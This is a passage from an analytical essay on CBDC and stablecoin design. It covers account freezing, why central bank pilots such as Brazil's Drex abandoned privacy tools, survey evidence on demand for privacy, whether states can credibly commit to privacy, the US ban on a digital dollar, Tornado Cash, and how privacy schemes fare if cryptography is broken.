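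The ban on programmable money is a legal promise about how the authorities will use the system. A court could enforce it, but the technology would not make it difficult to break. Software that checks a holding limit already tests each incoming payment against a rule and can reject it. Adding a test for the type of shop would be illegal, but it would be a modest technical change, particularly for banks, which know what kind of business each merchant runs. The ban also doesn't cover freezing, since a frozen digital euro is still interchangeable with any other once the freeze ends.

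### Stablecoins and the GENIUS Act

A stablecoin is a digital token that a private issuer promises to redeem for ordinary money, usually one US dollar. Stablecoins circulate on public blockchains, so people can hold them in their own wallets without a bank. President Trump told federal agencies in January 2025 not to create a CBDC. American law requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze their tokens, though supporters of Trump's decision often present stablecoins as the freer alternative.

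Trump signed the GENIUS Act on 18 July 2025, according to Paul Hastings' *The GENIUS Act*. The law, U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 27*, allows companies to issue payment stablecoins only if they have the technical capability to comply with "lawful orders", which it defines as orders that require an issuer to "seize, freeze, burn, or prevent the transfer of" its coins. The rules must take effect by January 2027.

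Either a court or a federal agency acting within its legal powers can issue a lawful order, so a freeze does not always need a judge's approval first. The Act provides some protection, because the definition that the Senate passed requires an order to specify the coins or accounts "with reasonable particularity". That should rule out an instruction to freeze the funds of everyone who supports a certain cause. People can also challenge an order afterwards.

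The largest issuers, Tether and Circle, could freeze coins long before the Act. Each coin's code contains a blacklist, and listed addresses can't send the coin. Circle's code also stops them from receiving it. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, and Circle froze about $75,000 worth of coins at the sanctioned addresses. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no power to sanction some of the program's code. As in Canada, the freeze took effect at once, long before a court ruled.

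### The case for lawful freezing

A payment system in which nobody could freeze money would help thieves. When a fraudster persuades someone to transfer her savings, her bank may have only minutes to stop the money before it moves through several accounts and abroad. Without freezing, a parent could also ignore a court order to pay child support, and a company that lost a lawsuit could empty its accounts before the winner collected.

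Sanctions also depend on freezing assets and blocking transactions. AMLP Forum's *Canada releases data on assets frozen and blocked transactions* reports that Canada has frozen about 140.2 million Canadian dollars under its sanctions on Russia since February 2022 and blocked transactions worth more than 317.5 million. The frozen assets are worth about 18 times the amount frozen during the convoy, but freezing them caused far less controversy in Canada.

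These cases justify the power to freeze particular people's money under certain conditions, but not the way Canada used it in 2022, when the police applied no objective standard and customers had no formal way to object. There are more humane ways to freeze accounts. In Germany, a person in debt can turn her bank account into one that protects roughly the first 1,500 euros each month from creditors. The Canadian Bankers Association has suggested exemptions for innocent joint account holders in any future emergency.

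### Whether privacy prevents control

Advocates of anonymous money often argue that a government can't block what it can't see. This is true of targeted freezes on blindly signed coins. Suppose the customer at the pharmacy had joined a protest with 2,500 francs of Taler coins on her phone, the most she can withdraw in a month under the Swiss terms. If the government had frozen her bank account, she could still have bought food and medicine for nine days without much trouble, because the issuer could not have told which coins were hers.

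Under a longer freeze, though, she couldn't replace her coins once they ran out. The government could also order the bank to refuse her withdrawals before the protest began. And since Taler identifies the businesses that receive money, the government could block petrol stations near the protest from redeeming coins, which would affect her along with everyone else. Anonymity would therefore protect the money she had already withdrawn, but not her access to the system.

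Bitcoin shows that money can resist freezing without being private. Its ledger is public, and the RCMP could list the addresses that received donations. But Newton Crypto, a trading platform, told the Canadian committee that it could not freeze coins in wallets whose keys users held themselves. It could only block payments from its own platform to the listed addresses. Stablecoins are also visible on public blockchains and can be held in the same kinds of wallets, but their issuers can freeze them because the token's code lets the issuer override the holder's control.

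A payment system can also combine strong privacy with strong control. In a design such as Platypus, a government could require one more zero-knowledge proof with every payment, showing that the payer's enrolled identity is not on a list of blocked people. The central bank would learn nothing about customers who passed. Someone on the list could not produce the proof, so she could not spend her money, although the bank would never know what she had tried to buy. The proof would work the same way whether the government listed convicted fraudsters or opposition members.

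A person who fears being cut off needs money that works without anyone's approval, and privacy alone does not provide this. Banknotes work this way unless the government cancels them. Payment chips that work offline come close, but the holder does not control the chip's software. If the chip has to reconnect every few weeks to stay valid, the government can block it then. Shops' devices could also download a list of blocked chips each night and refuse payments from them.

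### What automated decisions would add

People slowed the Canadian freezes at several points. Police officers chose the names and phoned some of the people on the list, and bank staff checked the names against account records. The bankers' association asked the government what the Order covered and raised the problem of rent and child support. As far as the association knew, none of them refused to take part, but they kept the number of frozen accounts in the hundreds.

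The Order did not limit how many accounts could be frozen. It covered anyone who supported the protests even indirectly, and required banks to check for such people continually. A government with AI could have used phone locations and number plates to identify everyone who had been near Parliament, then had banks freeze their accounts the same evening. Screening more people would also produce more mistakes. If software screened 30 million adults and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, 30,000 innocent people would lose access to their accounts, more than a hundred times the number of accounts the RCMP counted.

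Automation could also make freezes more precise. Software could exempt a spouse's half of a joint account, let rent and child support through, and release the money within minutes of a truck leaving the city. Each of these would have helped people in 2022. But the harm to families was also one reason the freezes were controversial. A government that could block only petrol purchases within 50 kilometres of the capital might restrict payments more often, because fewer bystanders would complain.

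One possible safeguard is to make each freeze lapse after, say, 48 hours unless a judge confirms it. At 15 minutes each, reviewing those 30,000 cases would take 7,500 hours, or about 500 judges working full time for two days. Most of the freezes would expire before anyone could look at them. The safeguard would stop working if judges approved cases in batches or let software read the files for them.

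## Why privacy features are dropped before digital currencies launch

Central banks have tested several of the designs that hide payers, amounts and balances. As far as outsiders can tell, no retail CBDC that people can use today includes any of them.

Nijsse and Pinto looked for the reasons by comparing 20 projects. They took every CBDC that an established tracker listed as launched, added six pilots, and then chose some prominent projects at earlier stages. They judged each by its public documents.

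| Stage | Projects | Privacy technology |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | Bahamas, China, Iran, Jamaica, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Russia | Mostly ordinary encryption and signatures. China and Kazakhstan advertise some anonymity but don't explain how it works |
| Pilot | Brazil, Eastern Caribbean, Ghana, India, Solomon Islands, Thailand | No confirmed anonymity |
| Proof of concept | Boston Fed with MIT, euro area, France, Japan | Zero-knowledge proofs, joint computation or offline chips in some designs |
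| Research | Britain, Norway, Switzerland | Blind signatures in Switzerland, zero-knowledge proofs and joint computation in Britain |

Nijsse and Pinto conclude that privacy weakens between proposal and launch. Their comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it compares different countries at one moment instead of following each project over time. Iran and Russia have launched currencies, while Norway and Switzerland are still doing research. Iran's central bank may never have had a strong privacy design to abandon. They also left cancelled projects, such as Canada's, out of their table.

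Projects that changed course are better evidence. The ECB explored anonymity vouchers in 2019, but its 2025 design doesn't include them. Brazil tested privacy tools and then dropped them.

Nijsse and Pinto acknowledge that because they relied on public documents, they could have missed undisclosed protections or undisclosed surveillance. They also didn't calculate an inter-coder reliability statistic, which measures how much two people's classifications of the same material agree beyond chance. This omission has little bearing on their analysis of the 20 projects, because it concerns the 67 academic papers they reviewed, where each author checked the other's coding.

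### Four explanations

The review gives four causes for the loss of privacy features:

- **Regulation.** Authorities insist on being able to see payments, and some privacy tools make that impossible.
- **Immature technology.** The strongest tools are slow and complicated, and nobody has proved them at the scale of a national payment system.
- **Liability.** In a two-tier system, regulators know which bank to blame for a missed crime. If nobody can read the payments, nobody can be responsible for monitoring them.
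- **Incentives.** Institutions pay for weak oversight through fines, fraud losses and international sanctions. The cost of weak privacy is spread across citizens, who aren't in the room when a project runs short of time or money.

Nijsse and Pinto have direct evidence for the first two obstacles, mainly from Brazil and Canada. They infer the other two from how the systems are organised and who gains from them. Both inferences are plausible, but confirming them would take interviews or internal records showing who cut a feature and why. They also argue that a tool must overcome all four obstacles to launch. GNU Taler has launched in Switzerland and hides only the payer's identity, which suggests that the regulatory obstacle depends on a tool's design.

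### What Brazil asked of its privacy tools

Brazil's Drex is the best-documented case, although it was less of a public currency than people often assume. The central bank would have issued digital money only to financial institutions, and customers would have held tokens issued by their banks, representing their deposits. In the pilot's first phase, from July 2023 to October 2024, 16 groups of firms tested trades in central bank money, deposits and government bonds.

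These assets were recorded on a shared ledger, and every participant had a copy. One bank could therefore have studied the transactions of another bank's customers, who were identified only by account codes instead of names. This was a serious problem under Brazil's bank secrecy law.

Banco Central do Brasil wanted to keep payments private from other banks, but not from the authorities. Its report on this phase, *Relatório do Piloto Drex*, lists the requirements for a privacy tool. The tool had to hide each transaction from participants with no part in it, while letting the authority responsible for each asset, such as the central bank for its own money, see every transaction and balance. That authority also had to be able to move money out of any wallet in exceptional cases provided for by law, regulation or contract.

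One of the tools, Anonymous Zether, came from JPMorgan and the software company Consensys. It encrypts balances so that the ledger can add to or subtract from them without decrypting them. Suppose bank A pays bank B 1,000 reais. A's software adds banks C and D to the transaction as decoys, with payments of zero. Other participants see four banks and four encrypted amounts, but can't tell which banks moved money. A zero-knowledge proof shows that A had enough money and that the amounts balance.

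That proof depends on A's exact balance, so a payment that reaches A before the proof is checked would invalidate it. Zether therefore freezes all balances for a fixed period, called an epoch, and updates them at the end. Epochs lasted six seconds for simple transfers, and each account could send only one transfer per epoch. Exchanging money for a bond took four messages, all within one 60-second epoch, and often failed.

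Zether also hid transactions from the central bank, which broke the disclosure requirement. The central bank couldn't tell which wallet held an asset. It couldn't freeze or seize the asset either, because only keys held on the user's behalf could move it.

| Tool | How it hid transactions | Timing in the tests | Other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous Zether | Encrypted balances and decoys | Epochs of 6 or 60 seconds | The two sides of a trade had to act in the same epoch |
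| Rayls | A separate private ledger for each institution | 10–60 seconds for a transfer, 1–4 minutes for a customer's bond purchase | An auditor could detect some cheating only afterwards |
| Starlight | Commitments, with the details stored outside the ledger | 15–20 seconds per transaction | It couldn't handle a trade involving three assets |

Gomes (2025), then deputy governor of Brazil's central bank, said in *Emerging technologies, lessons from Pix and Drex, and future perspectives* that the country's system for settling payments between banks could process 300 transactions a second. Drex could process 150 without a privacy tool and fewer than 10 with one called Rayls.

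According to the central bank's report, the tested version of Rayls hid transactions from the authorities, as Zether and Starlight did. Disclosure was therefore a problem for Rayls too, although Nijsse and Pinto attribute Zether's failure to a lack of disclosure and Rayls's to slowness. Rayls's 10 transactions a second is poor evidence of how fast private payments can be, because performance was outside the scope of this phase and nobody had tried to make Rayls faster. Project Tourbillon's blind signatures were over 200 times as fast, though Tourbillon handled only simple payments.

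### Whether Brazil chose the wrong tools

The central bank concluded that the privacy tools were too immature for a financial system. Nijsse and Pinto's analysis suggests instead that the bank tested tools that were never likely to meet its requirements. Other designs hide payments from the public while letting supervisors see them, but the off-the-shelf products in the pilot didn't do both.

The missing channel could probably have been added. Each transaction could have carried a copy that only the central bank could decrypt, with a zero-knowledge proof that the copy was accurate, much as in identity escrow. The central bank evaluated particular versions of the products, and its report leaves out later improvements.

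A supervisory channel would not have solved the programmability problem. The central bank wanted firms to build new services with smart contracts, and the computers on a shared ledger have to check that each contract follows its rules. If a loan requires bonds worth more than the debt, the computers can't directly compare the two values when both are encrypted. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the rule holds, but developers would have to write a suitable proof for each new kind of contract. Starlight was meant to make writing these proofs easier, but it couldn't handle three assets.

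The shared ledger may have been the more basic mistake. The central bank considered having the authorities keep the ledger and give each bank access only to the data it needed. This design would have met the privacy requirements much as an ordinary central database does, but the central bank did not test it because it wanted a decentralised system. According to Ledger Insights, the difficulty of combining new privacy tools with Hyperledger Besu, the pilot's blockchain software, also caused delays.

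In August 2025 Brazil's central bank announced that it would narrow Drex to a system for using assets as loan collateral, without a blockchain. It then decided to shut down the pilot's platform, which The Brazilian Report attributes to cost and privacy concerns. Fabio Araujo, the project's coordinator, blamed technological problems and a staff shortage, as quoted in Finadium's *Brazil shuts down CBDC platform, pivots to collateral facilitation*. Nijsse and Pinto's failure analysis doesn't account for the closure and still describes the pilot's second phase as ongoing.

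Drex is good evidence that regulators will reject a privacy tool that prevents them from seeing transactions. It is much weaker evidence about whether a central bank could offer citizens privacy from the state, because Brazil's central bank never aimed to do that.

### The Bank of Canada's assessment

Bank of Canada staff reached a more general version of Brazil's conclusion in *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for CBDC Solutions* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2025), which examines how privacy tools could fit into each part of a CBDC, from enrolling users to analysing data. They argue that encryption and access control aren't enough when several organisations share data, because privacy then depends mainly on the law. More advanced tools could protect data even while somebody is using it, but they slow systems down and make them more complex, and many are at an early stage.

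In 2020, the Bank's staff had similarly described zero-knowledge proofs and related methods as "in their infancy", according to The Block's *Bank of Canada researchers say zero-knowledge proofs are still too immature* (2020). The technology has improved since then. The PayOff and OpenCBDC prototypes described earlier are fast enough that speed alone no longer looks like a good reason to rule out private payments, though they don't prove that a complete system would work for a whole country.

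Central banks are partly responsible for the immaturity of privacy tools, because a tool that no central bank uses doesn't get the large-scale testing it needs to mature. Immaturity also doesn't seem to be why the Bank of Canada shelved the digital Canadian dollar. It did so in September 2024, four months before this assessment appeared, and its governor said there was no compelling case for going ahead.

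### What people say they want

If institutions have little reason to protect privacy, the public might still insist on it, and central bank consultations make this look likely. In an ECB consultation whose results were published in 2021, 41% of respondents chose privacy as the most important feature of a digital euro, more than chose any other. In a 2023 Bank of Canada consultation, more than half put control over their own data first, and about a third stressed anonymous payments.

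Both consultations were open to anyone, so they can't show what share of the population holds these views. If 1% of people cared intensely about financial privacy and were 50 times as likely as everyone else to respond, they would make up about a third of the responses. A 2022 study across the euro area by the research firm Kantar Public found that people cared most about being able to pay everywhere, according to *Predicting the Payment Preference for CBDC* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025).

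Consultations also don't make respondents give anything up. Someone can rank privacy first and still choose the app with the better discount.

Consultation responses show how many people are angry or worried enough to write in, which matters to politicians. The British government promised a privacy law for the digital pound after a large public response. But public concern can also stop a digital currency without making anyone's payments more private. The American order against a central bank digital currency cited individual privacy, yet it left Americans with the same bank accounts and financial reporting as before.

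### What people choose

Experiments can measure how much privacy changes people's choices. For *Central Bank Digital Currency and Privacy* (2023), Choi, Kim and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of South Koreans in November 2021 and analysed 3,514 responses. They randomly assigned each person to one of six groups of about 590.

Each group read about one of three designs. In the baseline design, a single public institution stored both identities and transactions. In another, two institutions stored them separately. The third offered vouchers, like the ECB's, for small anonymous payments. Half the respondents also read that a CBDC would keep banks and technology companies from using their data commercially. Everyone then said how they would pay for sensitive purchases, such as psychiatric care, and for ordinary ones, such as food.

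| Description of the CBDC | Effect in shops | Effect online |
|---|---|---|
| Separate storage | +7 | +11 |
| Anonymity vouchers | +5 | +9 |
| Baseline design, plus the information about commercial use | +6 | +4 |
| Separate storage, plus the information | +14 | +14 |
| Vouchers, plus the information | +11 | +12 |

The effects are percentage-point changes from the baseline in the share of people choosing a CBDC for sensitive purchases. The largest is an increase of about 60% relative to the baseline. For ordinary purchases, the design made almost no difference.

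Two of the results cast doubt on the idea that public demand will protect people from the state. Vouchers, the only option that left no record even for anti-money-laundering checks, did no better than storing records in two public institutions, which a government could order to combine their files. The effects were also larger among people less worried about intrusion by governments and companies. Perhaps the most worried respondents didn't believe the promises.

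*Predicting the Payment Preference for CBDC* reports the team's second experiment, which used the same survey sample. Each person made five choices, each between two invented payment methods that differed at random in nine ways, including fees, discounts and the information they disclosed. People were up to 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose a method that disclosed nothing. A 5% discount raised that likelihood by about 11 points, and a monthly fee of 5,000 won (about $3.50) lowered it by about 14. The paper estimates that people would pay about $0.65 a month to disclose nothing, compared with about $2 to use a card or app instead of banknotes.

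The two studies are compatible because privacy matters a good deal for a few purchases and very little for the rest, so its average value is low. That average could mislead a central bank, because the occasional sensitive payment can get somebody arrested or fired. The respondents also didn't know who would receive their information, and they were making survey choices with none of their own money at stake.

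In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) describe a field experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, run while thousands of students were receiving digital wallets for bitcoin. The researchers asked students for their friends' contact details and offered some of them free pizza in return. The pizza sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. The order in which wallets appeared on the screen also affected which ones students picked, often against their stated preferences, and more information about the trade-offs didn't help.

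This is good evidence that what people say about privacy is a poor guide to what they will do, but weaker evidence that they don't care about the state reading their payments. The students gave away other people's details, and a friend's email address is much less revealing than a bank statement. Pizza is also an immediate reward, while the harm from a lost record is uncertain and may come years later.

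The results on wallets suggest that designers should make privacy the default, because if few people will go to any trouble to get privacy, few will opt out of it. But an institution chooses the default, so public demand would have to influence that institution before the launch.

### Whether weak privacy explains low use

Nijsse and Pinto argue that launching without privacy has made it hard for CBDCs to attract users. Use has been low. The Bahamas had only about 2.5 million Bahamian dollars of its Sand Dollar in circulation, roughly six dollars per resident. China's e-CNY processed 3.48 billion transactions between the start of its pilot in 2019 and the end of November 2025, while Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, handles billions every month in a country with less than a sixth of China's population.

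Pix also counts against the privacy explanation. The central bank stores its data and processes its payments, so users get no special protection from the state. Gomes credits its success to low costs, ease of use and round-the-clock instant transfers. Chinese customers also prefer private-sector apps that collect a lot of data to the e-CNY, but Chaum's electronic cash failed in the 1990s despite its excellent privacy. Strong privacy seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for a payment system to succeed.

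Each launched currency also had more ordinary problems:

| Currency | Rival explanations for low use |
|---|---|
| Sand Dollar | Few shops accept it, and public education was poor |
| Nigeria's eNaira | Mobile money was already popular, people distrust the government's monetary system, and the eNaira requires a bank account |
| e-CNY | Alipay and WeChat Pay were already convenient |

Privacy concerns may still have contributed. Nijsse and Pinto cite worries about privacy and security among the reasons for reluctance in China, and distrust of a government is hard to separate from fear of what it will do with data. But none of the launched currencies offers strong, verifiable privacy, so they can't be compared with one that does. Nijsse and Pinto partly concede the point when they say that a CBDC has to be more useful than existing ways to pay, which privacy can't guarantee, and also has to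 earn citizens' trust, which privacy can help with.

They are less convincing when they contrast these currencies with the digital euro. They describe it as the largest project still advancing and one that built its privacy architecture first, but it has no users yet, and its online version would let banks see every payment. They also note that Canada and Japan consulted their citizens and never launched a digital currency, but the ECB consulted citizens too.

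*Public Demand and Financial Implications for Retail CBDC* (Kim, Kwon and Lee, 2025) reports another Korean survey experiment, in which design features didn't significantly change demand for a CBDC as a way to pay. The experiment varied features including cards, apps and interest, so the result doesn't settle whether privacy affects demand.

China has since begun an informal test of the rival explanations. The e-CNY started paying interest in January 2026, with no published improvement in its privacy. If many more people start using it, weak privacy was probably not the main obstacle to adoption.

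## Whether a state can bind itself through technology

A central bank that offers private payments has to persuade people that the privacy will last. Political scientists call a promise a credible commitment if breaking it later would hurt its maker or be impossible. Douglass North and Barry Weingast gave a classic example in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). English kings had trouble borrowing because nobody could force them to repay. The revolution of 1688 strengthened Parliament's control over public money. This limit on the government's power made lenders trust it more, so it could borrow more, and its debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years.

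A state's promises about privacy are harder to make credible than its promises to repay debt, because a lender notices a missed payment but a bank customer can't tell when an official has read her statement.

Grigg (2022), in *Central Bank Digital Cash*, predicts that people will reject a central bank's digital money unless it comes with a credible commitment to privacy. The popularity of Brazil's Pix suggests that he overestimates how much most people care about privacy. He is more convincing when he argues that authorities can change any privacy threshold at will. US tax officials tried to lower one reporting threshold to $600 a year, and Kenya's president ordered one raised to more than $10,000 per transaction.

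### Why surveillance might keep growing

Alston and Carugati's *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* explains why laws alone may fail to protect privacy. It uses "legibility" to mean what a state can reliably observe and act on, and "opacity" to mean how much stays out of the state's sight in practice.

The argument starts with incentives. Police, tax inspectors and border officials can do their jobs better when they have more information about people, and citizens often want them to have it, for example when a child is missing. Agencies therefore adopt new tools quickly, without anyone having to plan a surveillance state.

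Courts and legislatures correct a state's excesses, but they act late. The US government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk by 2006 under a 2001 law. The public found out in 2013, after a secret court had renewed the programme more than 30 times. Congress replaced it through the USA FREEDOM Act in 2015. A late correction rarely helps people whom the state has already investigated or prosecuted.

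Data also tends to remain after the rule limiting it has ended. A new law may restrict future collection while officials keep existing records and share them with other agencies. Alston and Carugati mention a lawsuit alleging that Oregon's state police let federal immigration authorities search state databases for years, despite the state's sanctuary law.

This leads to their most interesting claim, that surveillance would grow even if courts were unbiased. Suppose judges err equally often in favour of privacy and in favour of the state. If they protect privacy too much, a later government can start collecting again, but if they protect it too little, the state builds up records that it seldom gives back. Mistakes in the state's favour therefore last longer, and the overall level of surveillance rises.

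Alston and Carugati conclude that faster technology will make this drift unstoppable, because an accelerating loss of opacity will sooner or later outrun any correction. If opacity could be measured in units, and new technology removed 2 units a year while corrections restored 2, the total would stay the same. But if the annual loss grew by 0.2 units every year while corrections stayed at 2, the loss would reach 4 units in the tenth year, and society would by then have lost a net 11 units. Once losses outran corrections, citizens would depend on tools they can adopt for themselves, such as encrypted messaging and anonymous payments.

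### Corrections that worked

Alston and Carugati acknowledge that some corrections have succeeded, though all three of their examples fit the claim that corrections come late. Besides the FREEDOM Act, they cite *Riley v. California* (2014), which required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, and *Carpenter*, which protected phone location histories 42 years after *Miller* left bank records unprotected.

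The phone records fit the claim about old data less well. When bulk collection ended in November 2015, the National Security Agency (NSA) stopped its analysts from searching the old records, and said it would destroy them once lawsuits no longer required it to keep them. The replacement programme gathered more than 434 million call records in 2018. But that year the NSA began deleting everything the programme had collected since 2015, because phone companies had sent some records that the agency had no authority to receive. It later shut the programme down, and Congress let the legal authority expire in 2020. A government can evidently give up a large collection of data, although outsiders can't verify that no copies survive.

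Licence plate cameras are another mixed case. Flock Safety, founded in 2017, has placed about 90,000 cameras in some 6,000 American municipalities, which record around 20 billion plates a month. According to Alston and Carugati, the first comprehensive state law on such cameras took effect only in March 2026. By then, some cities had already refused or removed the cameras after public objections, a much faster correction than a Supreme Court ruling.

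The claim about acceleration is the weakest part of the theory. In the example above, the loss grows faster than the corrections only because the corrections stay at 2 units a year, and they might speed up too. Alston and Carugati don't measure either rate, so they can't show that the loss has already exceeded institutions' ability to respond. A more modest version of their theory seems right. Corrections can take a decade or more, and a commitment to privacy has to protect people in the meantime.

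### Who can undo a commitment

A state could commit itself to payment privacy by passing a law, publishing code that outsiders can check, never collecting the data, or not building a payment system.

| Commitment | Who can undo it | What it costs them | Would past payments be exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law against reading payment records | A legislature, or officials who misread or ignore the law | A public vote, or the risk of losing in court | Yes, if the records still exist |
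| Published code that outsiders can check | Whoever runs the system, by releasing a new version | Publicity, and perhaps the loss of users | Only if the old version kept readable records |
| Data never collected | Nobody for past payments; whoever can order collection for future ones | A new system, and a wait for new data to build up | No |
| A decision not to build | Any later government with enough political support | Money and several years of work | No, because nobody used the system |

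A law can be easy for the state to break. By one judge's count, the IRS broke the tax confidentiality law about 42,700 times while it was in force. Constitutional protection is harder to remove openly, since an amendment to the US Constitution needs approval from three quarters of the states. But in *Miller*, the Supreme Court left bank records outside the Fourth Amendment without any change to the text.

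Publishing code helps only if people can check that the system runs it. An outside expert can build a phone app from its published code and compare its fingerprint with that of the official app. Nobody outside the central bank can do the same for its servers. Blindly signed coins largely avoid this problem because the customer's phone does the blinding, so she doesn't have to trust the bank's software to protect her identity. With a ledger of codes she does have to trust it, since the bank could publish software that protects her privacy and run something else.

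Alston and Carugati also warn that because a zero-knowledge proof reveals so little, people may not object when the state asks for one more fact. A government that wanted every payer to prove she wasn't on a blacklist might meet less resistance than one that asked to see her name.

A company can limit what police can obtain from it by no longer holding the records, as Google did with location data. American police began asking Google to list every phone that had been near a crime scene, and such requests grew from a handful in 2016 to more than 11,000 in 2020. Google then moved location histories onto users' own phones, which left it with little to hand over. The Supreme Court heard a challenge to these requests only in April 2026, when the practice was already largely obsolete. Google could start storing location histories again, but it would still lack the movements it hadn't recorded in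 the meantime.

### The American ban on a digital dollar

The United States has chosen not to build a CBDC, under Executive Order 14178, which President Trump issued in January 2025. The order also revoked President Biden's order to study the idea, and a later president could revoke Trump's just as easily.

Opponents of a digital dollar therefore wanted a law. *The CBDC Conspiracy Theory That Became Law* (Reiners, 2026) describes their attempts. The House of Representatives passed a permanent ban in July 2025, but negotiators dropped similar language from the annual defence bill. In April 2026, House Republicans attached the ban to a bill renewing a foreign surveillance programme. The ban's sponsor, Rep. Emmer, called a CBDC a "weaponized surveillance tool" (Rep. Emmer's office, *Whip Emmer's CBDC Ban Legislation Sent to Senate*, 2026). The Senate renewed the programme without the ban.

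Congress finally passed a temporary ban as part of a housing law, the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, which took effect on 11 July 2026 without Trump's signature. It forbids the Federal Reserve from issuing a CBDC, directly or through an intermediary, until the end of 2030. Cooley's *Key Financial Services Provisions in the ROAD to Housing Act* points out that Congress could still authorise one before then. Some House members had objected to the expiry date while the bill was in the Senate, according to the *Letter on CBDC in 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026) from Rep. Fulcher's office.

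Reiners, who teaches at Duke University and considers the case for a digital dollar weak, found a larger gap. The ban covers only currencies recorded on a distributed ledger, a record that several computers keep jointly. It apparently doesn't cover a digital dollar on an ordinary central database, the kind of system the ECB is considering. This is a strange result for a law against surveillance, because a government could search a central database more easily than a distributed ledger. The law also exempts any dollar currency that is "open, permissionless, and private" and preserves the privacy of cash. Reiners thinks this leaves room for private issuers, although many stablecoins would not meet the description.

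The ban is also weak evidence that a state can restrain itself, because the government gave up something it didn't want. Reiners found no agency preparing to issue a digital dollar, and the banks and cryptocurrency firms that supported the ban would have had to compete with one. The ban does delay a digital dollar for some time, since a later government would have to pass a law or find a way around the ban, and then build the system. The European Commission proposed its digital euro law in 2023, and Europeans still can't use the currency.

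The ban also leaves the existing surveillance of bank accounts in place. Chris Giancarlo, a former financial regulator who campaigned for a private digital dollar, argued in 2023 that simply refusing to create one would entrench this surveillance. He was right that a ban doesn't reduce it, though a badly designed digital dollar could have made it worse.

### Outlawing the tool

Governments can also try to suppress privacy tools that other people have built. The best-known case is Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that the US Treasury sanctioned in August 2022.

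Suppose a customer deposits one ether, Ethereum's currency, in a pool along with a commitment to a secret number. Later she withdraws one ether to a new address, attaching a zero-knowledge proof that she knows the secret behind one of the deposits, without showing which. A serial number stops her from withdrawing twice. In 2020 the developers gave up their own power to change the main pools, which is about as strong a commitment as published code can offer.

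Americans who used Tornado Cash after the Treasury sanctioned it risked a penalty. The Treasury said that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used the program to launder stolen money. According to Alston and Carugati, the Treasury's sanctions office had never before targeted open-source software. The sanctions couldn't shut the program down, but they gave law-abiding people a good reason to stop using it. Anyone who kept using it had fewer people to hide among, so sanctions can weaken anonymity without changing any code.

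In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the appeals court ruled against the Treasury in November 2024, reasoning that code nobody can change is not "property" under the sanctions law. The developers' decision to give up control therefore helped defeat the sanctions. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025, and a second appeals court then dismissed a similar case as moot, according to Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers*. The ruling offers narrow protection because it interprets a statute that Congress could amend to cover software.

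The developers were easier to reach than their software. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years in prison, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another founder, Roman Storm, on a charge related to unlicensed money transmission, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. Prosecutors want to try him again on those two charges. The judge has postponed the retrial to 26 April 2027 while she considers his request for an acquittal, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Even if Storm wins, other programmers may decide that writing such software isn't worth the risk.

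Tornado Cash still works despite the sanctions and prosecutions. In November 2026 a hacker began moving tens of millions of dollars from a $270 million theft through it, according to *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* (Barrington, 2026). Such use shows why governments wanted to stop it. Alston and Carugati object that an executive agency sanctioned software before Congress had debated the practice, but they don't say whether the government was right about Tornado Cash.

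The European Union has restricted anonymous cryptocurrency through ordinary legislation. From 10 July 2027, its anti-money-laundering regulation will forbid banks and cryptocurrency firms from keeping anonymous accounts, or accounts that let customers hide their transactions, including with coins designed for anonymity. The rule doesn't stop people from holding such coins in their own wallets, and it exempts software makers who don't control customers' money. A European could therefore keep Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides payers and amounts, but would struggle to exchange it for euros at a regulated firm. It is less clear how the rule would apply to GNU Taler, which stores coins on the customer's phone instead of in an account.

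By Alston and Carugati's standard, the EU acted better than the US Treasury, because elected legislators debated the restriction and gave three years' notice. But the result may be worse for someone who wants to pay privately. In both places the authorities pressured the regulated firms that connect private money to the rest of the economy, and no code can force those firms to accept that money.

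### What code-breaking would reveal

A technical commitment can also fail because someone breaks the mathematics behind it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers testing unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and the findings did not affect the new US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Three days earlier, the NSA had called for a faster move to quantum-resistant cryptography, warning in a release that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

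Identity escrow is vulnerable to this kind of attack because every payment carries the payer's encrypted name. Someone who copied the records in 2027 and broke the encryption in 2040 could read all the names without the keyholders' help. The central bank could re-encrypt its own records in the meantime, but not the stolen copy.

Blindly signed coins would keep purchases private despite any advance in code-breaking, because the bank's record of a withdrawal fits every possible coin equally well and so contains nothing that links a buyer to a purchase. An attacker who broke the signature scheme could forge coins but not find out who had bought what.

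The commitments used for hidden balances, of the form gᵛhʳ, have the same property. For any amount v, some random number r produces the same commitment, so breaking the scheme would not reveal a customer's balance, though it would let her create money by claiming a different one.

Cryptographers have proved that no commitment of this kind can protect unconditionally against both exposure and counterfeiting. If a sealed value could contain any amount, someone with unlimited computing power can find a way to open it as a different one, and if it could contain only one amount, they can work out what it is. Designers therefore have to decide whether a codebreaking breakthrough would expose people's payments or allow counterfeiting. A central bank has a reason to put preventing counterfeiting first, because counterfeiting would hurt the bank immediately, while exposure would hurt its customers,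 perhaps decades later.

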